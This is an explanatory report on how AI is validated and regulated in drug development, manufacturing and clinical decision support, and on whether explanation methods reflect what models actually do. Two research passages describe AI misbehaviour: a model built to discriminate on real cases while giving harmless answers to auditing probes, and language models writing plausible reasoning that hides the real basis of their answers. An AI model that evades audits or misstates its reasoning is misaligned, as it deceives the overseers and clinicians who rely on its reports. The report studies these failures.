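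Updates by another company remain the hardest part to control. The FDA is considering letting device makers submit plans in advance that describe the changes they expect and how they will test them, so that they need not apply again for each change. Suppliers of language models could also give the agency confidential information about their products, under a scheme that Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary. Covington reports that the FDA also asked about contracts and technical controls for detecting a supplier's updates. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years, because the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

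## How AI is validated in drug development and manufacturing

Drug companies use image-recognition models for different jobs. A model trained on pictures of cells can rank laboratory compounds, one trained on biopsy slides can help choose patients for a trial, and one trained on photographs of vials can help decide whether to release a batch of medicine. A badly ranked compound may waste a few weeks of chemists' work, but the compound has to pass many more tests before anyone takes it. A misread biopsy could put a patient into the wrong trial, and a wrongly released batch could reach thousands of people.

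Companies and regulators begin by defining a model's context of use, the specific role it plays in answering a specific question. This is the drug-development counterpart of intended use, and it determines how much testing the model needs. A 5% error rate might be excellent for ranking compounds but unacceptable for releasing an injectable drug.

### The FDA's seven steps

The main American proposal is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that want to use a model's output as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers animal and human studies, manufacturing, and safety monitoring after sale. It does not cover drug discovery, such as the ranking of compounds, or office work such as drafting an application. The company works through seven steps:

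1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

Model risk has two parts. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely the harm is. The company rates the consequence as if no model were involved, so a model's accuracy does not lower the rating.

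The FDA gives no formula for combining the two parts and leaves the ratings to expert judgement. A company has a reason to rate its model as low-risk, because the agency may then ask for very little information about it. As its main safeguard, the FDA urges companies to discuss the rating and the plan with its staff before doing the work.

### Deciding which trial participants can go home

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after each dose, although some were at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. Nothing else would inform the decision, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong answer is also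 high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help, and the model risk is therefore high.

The FDA gives no figures for Drug A, but a simple example shows how much depends on the other evidence. Suppose that 20 of 400 participants would have the reaction, and that the model rates 18 of those 20 as high-risk, along with 114 of the other 380. The remaining 268 participants go home, and 2 of them have the reaction there.

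Now suppose the company adds a separate blood test, which identifies 80% of the people who would have the reaction and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A participant goes home only if the model and the test both indicate low risk. If their errors are unrelated, about 240 people go home. Over ten such trials, about 4 people would have the reaction at home, compared with 20 with the model alone. But about 28 more people in each trial would spend the night in hospital.

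The consequence of a wrong decision is still high, but the model has less influence because patients are no longer sent home on its output alone. The model risk would probably fall to medium, which is how the FDA rated another example with low influence and high consequence.

The company has to specify how it will combine the two results. If either a low-risk rating or a clear blood test were enough to send someone home, about 56 people would have the reaction at home over the ten trials, far more than with the model alone. The model's influence would also remain high.

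The blood test also has to add new information. The FDA's model already uses laboratory values, and if one of them measures the same thing as the blood test, the model and the test will tend to miss the same people. In the worst case, the test would miss both people the model missed, and the company would get a lower risk rating without making the trial safer.

A similar doubt applies to the FDA's manufacturing example, in which a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. The agency rates the model's influence as low because staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch. That sample would reveal a fault that affected most vials, but it could easily miss scattered underfilled vials, for which the camera is effectively the only check. If 1% of vials were underfilled, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

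### The evidence a company has to produce

For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for many details, including the model's inputs, outputs and structure, and why the company chose that kind of model. It may also ask where the development data came from, how people labelled them, and why they suit the context of use. If the company started from a model that someone else had trained, the FDA may ask which data that developer used.

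The test data must be independent of the development data. A company could use patients from a different trial or health system, or products from different batches. It has to justify any overlap between the two sets. All performance figures need confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the person and the model together.

The FDA sets no minimum score, though it expects stricter criteria for riskier models. Any such criterion is hard to meet when the harm is rare. If the company tested its Drug A model on 20 past reactions and the model caught all of them, the model could still miss about one in seven reactions. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 reactions, and few trials of a tolerable drug would produce that many.

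If the evidence falls short, step 7 lets the company add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, collect more development data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or give up that use of the model. This flexibility is sensible because a model that is too weak to rely on alone may still be useful alongside a good laboratory test. The company reports its findings and agrees with the FDA whether to submit the report or keep it ready for an inspection.

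Some models stay in use for years, especially in factories. For these, the company plans how often to measure performance and what will trigger a new test. The FDA accepts that some models will update automatically as they receive new data, and asks manufacturers to evaluate those changes as well as deliberate ones.

The guidance does not appear to be final, since the FDA still marked it "not for implementation" in June 2026. Clinical Trial Vanguard reports that an FDA speaker said the final version would have more example uses and more advice on managing models after deployment.

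Leadership changes may have slowed the work. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, Makary, and its chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work on AI. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

### Europe's draft rules for factories

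European regulators have proposed stricter rules for manufacturing. Inspectors use the European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines when they visit drug factories. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new annex to these guidelines. *Annex 22* applies to AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

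In those applications, companies could use only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. That excludes models that keep learning while in use. It also excludes generative AI, including large language models, because its outputs can vary. Companies could still use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

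The restriction follows from how factories validate equipment. Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that yesterday's test is evidence about today only if the system is still essentially the same. But a fixed model may be inaccurate. It could miss the same kind of crack in a vial every time, so the company still has to test it.

Suppose a company wants a camera system to replace the people who inspect vials for cracks and particles. Under PIC/S's draft, an expert in the process must describe every kind of vial the model will inspect, including those with rare defects and those from different production lines, and set the scores the model has to reach. The company approves the description and the scores before testing begins, so nobody can lower the pass mark after a disappointing result.

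The pass mark must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. If inspectors catch 85% of defective vials and wrongly reject 2% of good ones, the model must catch at least 85% and wrongly reject no more than 2%. According to Drapeau, most companies have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. Measuring it would be worthwhile even if the company then kept its inspectors. The draft has no rule for a model that catches 92% of defects but rejects 4% of good vials, though that might be a good trade-off for an injectable drug.

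### Keeping the test data separate

The most detailed rules in PIC/S's draft concern the independence of test data. A company can collect the data after it has finished building the model, or set them aside before training starts. If it sets them aside, the people who build the model must never have had access to them. The company must keep the test data in one controlled place, make no copies elsewhere, and log everyone who opens or changes them.

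Employees who have seen a model's test data should not help to train that model. If an organisation is too small to separate the roles, such an employee may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. A physical object that appeared in the training photographs, such as a vial, generally cannot be used in the final test, even in a new photograph.

The company also records how many times it has used each set of test data, because repeated testing can make a model look better than it is. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the camera system on the same 200 defective vials, and each version's true detection rate is 85%. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will probably score about 90% by luck. An inspector who saw a record of 20 tests would have reason not to trust that score.

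The test data must cover common and rare cases, with enough examples in each subgroup for a reliable result. The company should verify the labels, for example by having several experts examine each vial, and should avoid test data generated by AI. It keeps the plan, the results, the data and sometimes the vials. It also reviews which image features drove the model's decisions.

These rules are demanding, but an inspector can check most of them, for example by looking for a developer's name in an access log. CHAI's model card is harder to check because a vendor can fill in much of it vaguely.

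### When the model moves to another site

The PIC/S draft also covers what happens after launch. If the model, its surrounding system or the production process changes, the company must consider retesting the model and justify any decision not to. Staff monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs are still the kinds the expert described. If the model's confidence in an answer is low, the company should consider having it return "undecided".

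In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a failure that these checks might have caught. A European drug company had built a tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The tool proposed a rating from a description of each incident, and the quality team approved it. The ratings looked reasonable individually, but when the company compared several months of them by site, it found that one site had never received a high rating.

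The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and, when they were absent, rated incidents as low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal assessment, a form of local validation, before it uses the tool at a site that did not supply training data.

The case also raises doubts about one of the draft's compromises. The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision and the company monitors that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual job. At Bhandari's client, a person approved every rating, but the error still got through because nobody could see the pattern in a single case. One consultant's account can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that companies should review results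 in bulk as well as one at a time.

### Industry's objections to the draft

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. GMP Publishing reports that the main objection was to banning particular technologies, such as language models, instead of judging each use by its risk. IFPMA (2026), the drug industry's international federation, also highlighted the exclusion in a paper on AI in manufacturing. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations including EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, asked regulators to allow generative AI even in critical applications if companies had a robust way to control the risk. Regulators took no position on the request, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of the meeting (EMA, 2026).

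The industry has a reasonable point about consistency, since the FDA's draft ties the burden of proof to model risk and excludes no technology. A language model that suggests which past incidents an investigator should read is much less dangerous than one that decides whether to release a batch. But the European draft already allows language models in work with no direct effect on patients, products or data. The disagreement is therefore only about critical uses, where companies need to show that the European draft's tests can work for language models.

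Some of them would be hard to apply. Varying output is probably the easiest problem to solve, because engineers can largely remove it by switching off the model's random sampling. Training data are a harder problem, because, as Drapeau points out, a company using another firm's language model cannot inspect the text the model was trained on, and so cannot prove that the text excluded its test cases or near copies of them. A high score might therefore reflect memorized answers.

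A language model also gives no reliable warning when it is wrong, since it can assign high probability to a fluent but false sentence, and this undermines the "undecided" option. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can change it without the drug company's knowledge, a problem similar to that of an AI scribe that is updated monthly.

Drapeau proposes testing the reviewer and the model together. A reviewer would qualify to use one version of one system for one task, and would need to requalify if any of these changed. The test would include known kinds of failure, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The idea is practical and resembles how drug factories already qualify staff for sterile work. Its main weakness, which Drapeau acknowledges, is that people tend to trust a machine's output and may miss errors that are written as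 confidently as correct statements.

According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 after the company used AI-generated specifications and production records that its quality unit had not adequately reviewed. The FDA relied on an existing rule about the quality unit's responsibilities, so it did not need new AI guidance to act.

The EMA has begun to reconsider the exclusion. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss guardrails, meaning technical limits on what a model can do or output. EFPIA representatives gave the industry's opening comments and led the session on adaptive and varying models, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for experts, including how to validate a model that keeps changing and whether there are critical decisions for which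 no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The EMA's inspectors had planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. Until the text is final, regulators may soften the proposed exclusion of generative AI.

### Shared principles and industry guides

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development, covering everything from laboratory studies to monitoring after sale. According to summaries by the FDA and the law firm Hogan Lovells, they call for:

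- human-centred design
- an approach based on risk
- adherence to standards
- a clear context of use
- expertise from several disciplines
- data governance
- good practice in developing models
- assessment of performance
- management throughout the model's life
- clear essential information

Few people would disagree with any of these principles, which is partly why two agencies could agree on them. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that they indicate what future guidance may contain but are not formal guidance. A company could not use them to work out how many patients it needs to test its Drug A model, or who should approve the result.

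| | Documents | Test data | Sign-off | Could an inspector check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Plan and report, more detailed for riskier models | Independent of development data, with any overlap justified | The company and the FDA can each find the evidence insufficient | Partly; it sets no minimum performance |
| Draft Annex 22 | Intended use, test plan, results and access logs | Representative, large enough and closed to the model's developers | A process expert is responsible for the intended use and pass mark | Yes; the model must at least match the process it replaces |
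| Joint principles | Clear essential information | Good data governance | Expertise from several disciplines | No |

Industry groups such as the Pistoia Alliance, TransCelerate and PHUSE (a society for people who analyse clinical trial data) can advise a company but cannot approve its model. ISPE, a society for pharmaceutical engineers, published a guide to AI in 2025 as part of its GAMP series on validating computer systems. A drug company can use the guide to organise its work, but regulators and inspectors will judge the results against their own rules.

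The trade associations' requests suggest that companies find the official principles too general. At the February meeting, the associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples of the evidence a model needs, with lighter requirements for low-risk uses and small companies. They also asked when companies may use generative AI in an application and whether they must disclose it. Regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because so much depends on context, and that companies remain responsible for complying with the law.

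That is a fair answer to a request for a universal pass mark, but regulators could still publish fuller examples. The FDA's examples stop at step 3, before the expensive work begins. A completed plan for the Drug A model, with its sample size and pass mark, would help companies more than another principle added to the existing ten.

The EMA is targeting 2027 for guidance on AI in clinical development and spring 2027 for a consultation on AI in drug-safety monitoring, according to notes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026). The EMA and the FDA are also writing a shared glossary, which could prevent mistakes over terms such as "validation data". Engineers often use that phrase for the data they use to adjust a model during development, whereas a regulator may take it to mean data for an independent test.

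### Whether the frameworks make acceptance more likely

Regulators see more AI than they used to. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* states that its drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. The FDA has since reported more than 1,000, but that count also includes submissions to its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Neither figure shows how often reviewers accepted the AI results, or whether the companies had followed anything like the seven steps.

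Regulators have qualified one tool, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for fatty liver disease. Qualification means companies can use it for that purpose without proving its worth again in each trial. The pathologist remains responsible for the final reading, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The case fits the FDA's framework, since the tool has a narrow role and an expert checks its output. But one case cannot show that the framework led to acceptance, because a well-tested tool might have been accepted without it.

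It is just as hard to show that the frameworks affect companies' willingness to use AI. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that uncertainty and a lack of specific rules are slowing adoption in factories. This is plausible, since a manufacturer that misjudges what regulators require risks a rejected batch or a warning letter. But Arnold & Porter is a law firm that advises such manufacturers, so it would be expected to argue this. Clear rules can also discourage a use as easily as encourage it. For example, if the draft of Annex 22 became final unchanged, it would clearly prohibit manufacturers from using language models in critical work.

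This is thin support for the idea that following a framework makes regulators or companies more willing to accept AI results. The FDA could test the idea by comparing submissions in its files that included a credibility plan with similar ones that did not. It could record how many questions reviewers asked, how long the review took, and whether reviewers relied on the model's output. It would have to match the submissions by model risk, because companies are likely to write the most careful plans for the models that reviewers are most inclined to doubt.

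## What explanations the standards ask for, and what explanations can show

Many standards writers hope that explanations will help a nurse judge whether a sepsis warning is right about a particular patient. They ask for quite different kinds of explanation, and researchers disagree about how much any of them can show.

Suppose three vendors all call their sepsis models explainable. Vendor A publishes a full model card, which provides transparency about the model but is the same for every patient. Vendor B sells a points score simple enough for a nurse to redo by hand, so its customers, unlike those of A and C, can see exactly how the model reached its answer. Vendor C sells a large neural network and accompanies each warning with a post-hoc explanation that ranks the inputs that raised the patient's risk.

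CHAI's terms for explanation are easy to confuse. It uses "intelligibility" as the general term, which covers explainability, defined as insight into why a system made a specific decision, and interpretability, defined as understanding the cause and effect behind an output in human terms. A vendor could reasonably describe the same heat map as either. FUTURE-AI is clearer about documentation. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, it puts records of the data and continuing audits under "traceability" and keeps explainability as a separate principle.

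An explanation can cover the whole model (a global explanation) or a single output (a local one). The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on the subject in March 2025. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, participants thought global explanations were useful for regulators and local ones more relevant to clinicians.

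### How SHAP ranks a model's inputs

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used method for ranking a model's inputs, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payment is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

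Take a sepsis model with two inputs, pulse and lactate, and a patient for whom both are high.

| What the software knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Pulse only | 10% |
| Lactate only | 15% |
| Both | 40% |

If the software adds pulse first, pulse raises the risk by 5 points and lactate by another 30. If it adds lactate first, lactate gets 10 points and pulse gets 25. SHAP averages the two orders:

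pulse = (5 + 25) ÷ 2 = 15 points

lactate = (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points

The two values add up to 35 points, the gap between 5% and 40%. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. A model with 20 inputs has about a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so most software works from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for that type of model.

A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so to find the prediction for "pulse only", the software fills in lactate values from other patients and averages the results. The choice of those patients can change the explanation. Suppose another model ignores pulse and predicts a 25% risk for this patient from lactate alone. If the software fills in lactate values from all patients, the average prediction stays at 5% when the patient's pulse is added, so pulse gets 0 points and lactate gets 20. If it uses only patients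 with a similarly fast pulse, many of them will have high lactate too, and the average might rise to 10%. Pulse then gets 2.5 points and lactate 17.5, although the model does not use pulse.

Vendors can legitimately calculate SHAP values in two ways. One describes only the model's arithmetic, while the other also reflects how pulse and lactate are correlated in real patients. A nurse who sees "pulse: +2.5" cannot tell which method the vendor chose.

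SHAP also explains the prediction, not the illness, so the 20 points for lactate don't mean that lowering the patient's lactate would cut the risk of sepsis by 20 points.

### How heat maps work

A heat map gives a similar explanation for images, colouring each area by how much it affected the output. The simplest method covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the model. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.80. The score falls to 0.35 when a patch covers the lower right lung, but only to 0.79 when a patch covers one corner. The software colours the lower right lung red and the corner blue.

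Running the model hundreds of times is slow, so most methods use the network's internal calculations to estimate which areas of the image affect its output. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses one of the network's last layers, which represents the image as a coarse grid. Its heat maps are therefore too blurry to outline a small fracture.

### What the standards writers ask for

CHAI addresses explanation partly through the choice of model. In its pre-pilot checklist, CHAI asks whether a simpler method would do as well, and whether the team has defined the model type, documented every input and justified the design against other benchmarks. A team that finds a simpler method would do as well may choose a points score, which needs no separate explanation. CHAI also wants a way to assess how well users understand the system, and its guide lists interpretability among the common criteria for judging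 a pilot.

FUTURE-AI does not require explanations. It recommends discussing the need for them before building the model, as *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes. This is sensible, since a radiologist who can check a suspected bleed on the scan needs less explanation than a nurse who sees only a risk score. If developers provide explanations, FUTURE-AI recommends evaluating them with the people who will use them.

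In June 2024 the American, Canadian and British device regulators issued joint principles, published by FDA as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, information that could affect risks and patient outcomes should reach everyone who deals with the device, including patients and insurers. The regulators include a model's logic in that information only when it is available, so a manufacturer can follow the principles without explaining an opaque network's outputs.

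BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide to managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, goes a little further. As the MHRA describes it, explanations should include the weight of each input where possible. A manufacturer that cannot fully explain its model should justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways.

The draft of Annex 22, which covers drug factories, has the most specific requirements. PIC/S wants companies testing a critical model to record which features contributed to each decision, such as rejecting a vial. Where applicable, they should use heat maps, SHAP or LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one case with a simple one. Someone then reviews the features before the company approves the test results. If the heat maps for cracked vials keep highlighting the label, the reviewer has found a serious fault before the model reaches the production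 line.

This reviewer has a much easier job than the nurse, because the reviewer can compare hundreds of heat maps, already knows which vials were cracked, and has no patient waiting. But PIC/S does not ask the company to check that the heat maps are accurate.

The "undecided" option in PIC/S's draft depends on a confidence score, which companies log for each output during testing where applicable. The score doesn't explain the output, but it can be more useful than an explanation. Suppose a model misjudges 60 of 10,000 vials and assigns low confidence scores to 200, including 45 of those 60. An inspector could correct three quarters of the errors by rechecking those 200 vials, just 2% of the total. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 vials would contain only about one error, so the company also has to test whether low scores identify likely errors.

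### The FDA's independent-review condition

In the United States, explanations can affect whether the FDA regulates a product. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

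The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it last reissued on 29 January. To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- identify the inputs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
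- give relevant facts about the patient with each output, including any missing or unexpected data

The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Complexity and trade secrets do not exempt a developer from the condition, though the developer may meet it in some other way. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the facts that matter most to the decision to come first.

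One example in the FDA guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly stated its purpose and users. It still fails the review condition because doctors can't tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A good model card would supply most of this information, but showing which variables influenced a recommendation requires an explanation of that individual output.

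Software for patients with chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily steps with those of similar patients and points out days with no data or unusually variable counts. A doctor can judge that comparison without SHAP values.

The FDA treats software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, however good its explanation. It reasons that a clinician with an urgent decision to make is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people rely on software more heavily when they are rushed. This is the right approach, because it makes the FDA's own review the safeguard where an explanation would help least.

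The boundary is unclear, however. The FDA's 2022 guidance put the limit on urgent decisions under the condition about supporting a professional's judgement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved it to the review condition but still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples help only a little. Software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours is a device, but software that makes a similar prediction of future risk may not be. The FDA also treats predicting a hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, although doctors may have days to act on it.

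A developer that wants to avoid device regulation now has a strong reason to offer explanations, but a weaker one to make sure they are accurate. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases", and does not describe a test of whether a list of key variables matches the model. Heat maps don't help a developer avoid device regulation, because software that analyses medical images is a device anyway.

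| Standard | Method it names | Check on the explanation's quality |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI's documents | Heat maps, as an example on the model card | A way to assess how well users understand the system |
| FUTURE-AI | None | Evaluation with users, with no pass mark |
| Regulators' transparency principles | None | No specific test |
| Draft Annex 22 | SHAP, LIME or heat maps, where applicable | Review of the features, but no test of the method |
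| FDA's review condition | None | Usability testing in some cases |

### Whether explanations match the model

The argument for requiring an explanation with each output has three premises:

1. The explanation reflects how the model actually reached the output.
2. Clinicians can interpret the explanation correctly.
3. This lets them recognise outputs that are wrong.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps are faithful by replacing the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers. A faithful heat map should then change completely. Grad-CAM's did, but some other methods still produced nearly the same picture, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. A doctor could find such a map convincing, because those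 edges often outline a tumour or a bone.

Passing this test shows only that a heat map depends on the model. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating disease. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven were less accurate than the radiologists. It is hard to tell from this result alone whether the heat maps misrepresented the model or correctly showed that it relied on the wrong part of the image.

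Developers can also rig an explanation, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the artificial ones and gave harmless answers to them, so the explanations pointed to harmless inputs. Few medical vendors are likely to do this, but an auditor who relied only on SHAP values would not catch one that did.

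Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a more basic objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. Suppose a short set of rules reproduces a network's decisions for 95% of patients. For the other 5%, the rules explain a decision the network did not make, and the doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

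This objection is strongest against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. SHAP values add up exactly to the prediction when calculated in full, so they are not wrong in the same sense, but they show less than most users think. In the example with two inputs, most of the risk came from having a fast pulse and high lactate together, but SHAP split the risk between them into 15 and 20 points, which hid their combined effect.

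A vendor can at least test its explanations, commonly by checking whether changing the highest-ranked inputs affects the prediction more than changing low-ranked ones. The test is imperfect because changing one input alone can create an impossible patient, such as one with the blood pressure of someone in shock and an otherwise healthy record. It would still identify a ranking that had little to do with the model.

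### Whether clinicians can interpret them

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) focuses on individual patients and describes an interpretability gap, which arises because a person still has to decide what an explanation means. A heat map over part of a lung shows where the important pixels are, but not whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart, or some quirk of the X-ray machine. Doctors tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for.

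Rudin gives an example from a network that recognises objects in photographs. For one picture of a dog, the heat map of the evidence for "husky" looks much like the heat map of the evidence for "flute", and both highlight the dog's face. Anyone who saw only the husky map would think the network was relying on sensible evidence.

Rankings of inputs have the same gap. A SHAP display for the sepsis score that gave points for a lactate test might put "lactate test" at the top. A developer could recognise that the test reflects doctors' suspicions, but a nurse might reasonably think the entry means that the lactate was high.

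Better design can narrow the gap. The display could separate "test ordered" from "result high", and show the patient's values beside those of similar patients. Participants in the MHRA's workshop favoured a short summary with more detail for those who want it, because too much explanation can reduce confidence and too little can encourage blind trust. They also recommended testing explanations carefully with users. The gap is harder to close for heat maps, because highlighting the right part of an image still doesn't give the reason for a prediction.

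### Whether they expose errors

Explanations help a nurse catch false warnings only if they look different for false warnings than for correct ones. Suppose a model gives 200 warnings a month, of which 40 are correct. The nurse ignores any warning whose explanation looks odd, for example because it relies on a racing pulse just after surgery. If 30% of the false warnings and 10% of the correct ones look odd, the nurse ignores 48 false warnings and 4 correct ones. Of the 148 warnings that remain, 36 (24%) are correct, compared with 20% of the original 200.

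If odd explanations are equally common among false and correct warnings, at 20%, the nurse ignores 32 false warnings and 8 correct ones. The share of correct warnings among those the nurse acts on stays at 20%, and twice as many patients with sepsis go without a response. A vendor could measure how common odd explanations are in each group by showing clinicians the explanations for past warnings with known outcomes, which would be a more useful quality test than any in the table above.

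The best-known successes of explanation methods came from researchers who could study many cases without time pressure. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used heat maps and other methods to examine models that detected Covid on chest X-rays. They found that the models relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how patients were positioned. Both differed between the hospitals that supplied the Covid images and those that supplied the rest. The models also performed worse in tests at new hospitals, which exposed the weakness, but the heat maps helped to show why.

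Ghassemi and colleagues agree that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model, but think they cannot justify trusting its output for a particular patient. They would base that trust on thorough validation. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* reports that some specialists take the same position and want trust to be based on testing and prospective studies of patient outcomes.

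*Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of the field, defends explainability as "a clinical and ethical imperative". It accepts that explanations may be unstable or misleading, but expects a clinician's supervision to make up for this. That defence is weak, because a clinician who can see only the explanation cannot tell when it is misleading. The MHRA's participants argued more convincingly that patients need some account of how a decision about them was made to give informed consent, and that explanations make it easier to work out who was responsible when something goes wrong. These are good reasons to want explanations even if explanations catch few errors, but they depend on the explanations being faithful.

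### Using a model that people can read

Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start, so that the model is its own explanation. Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. The MHRA lists the same conclusion among the findings of its earlier work.

The best evidence that readability matters comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. People could inspect the effect of each input on a graph, and the model was about as accurate as more complicated ones. The graphs showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them so intensively. But a hospital that used the predictions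 to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed care.

In this case, validation alone would not have revealed the danger. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care and survived, so the model's predictions for them were accurate. An external test at any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way would have given the same result. The researchers noticed the danger because they could read the model and knew some medicine. They could then correct the graph for asthma by hand, which is nearly impossible in a large neural network.

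Rudin's case is weaker for images and text. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can write a useful points score for a CT scan. Some researchers, including Rudin's group, build networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples, but a person still has to judge what the parts have in common. Readable models can also become unreadable as they grow. Few nurses could follow a score with 200 inputs, even if each step were simple addition.

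The developer of a sepsis model that uses vital signs and laboratory results should have to show that an interpretable model performs worse before selling an opaque one. CHAI's question about simpler alternatives comes close to this requirement. For a model that analyzes scans, hospitals mostly have to rely on validation and use heat maps to find faults.

### Written reasoning from language models

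A language model's explanation can look much better than a heat map because the model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. The MHRA's participants discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, and the other matches them to treatments in guidelines, trials and lists of approved drugs. Doctors see a summary, the suggested options and the steps that led to them. The developers also wrote a plain-language statement of how the system works.

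Participants thought the steps were a useful starting point for the doctors who meet to discuss a case. They wanted the software to show which sources it had not used, since a doctor might otherwise assume it had used them all. They also worried about facts that rarely appear in records, such as a patient's home circumstances or preferences.

OncoFlow extracts some facts with fixed rules, which can be traced. But a language model generates its written reasoning in the same way as any other text, and that reasoning may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the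 pattern.

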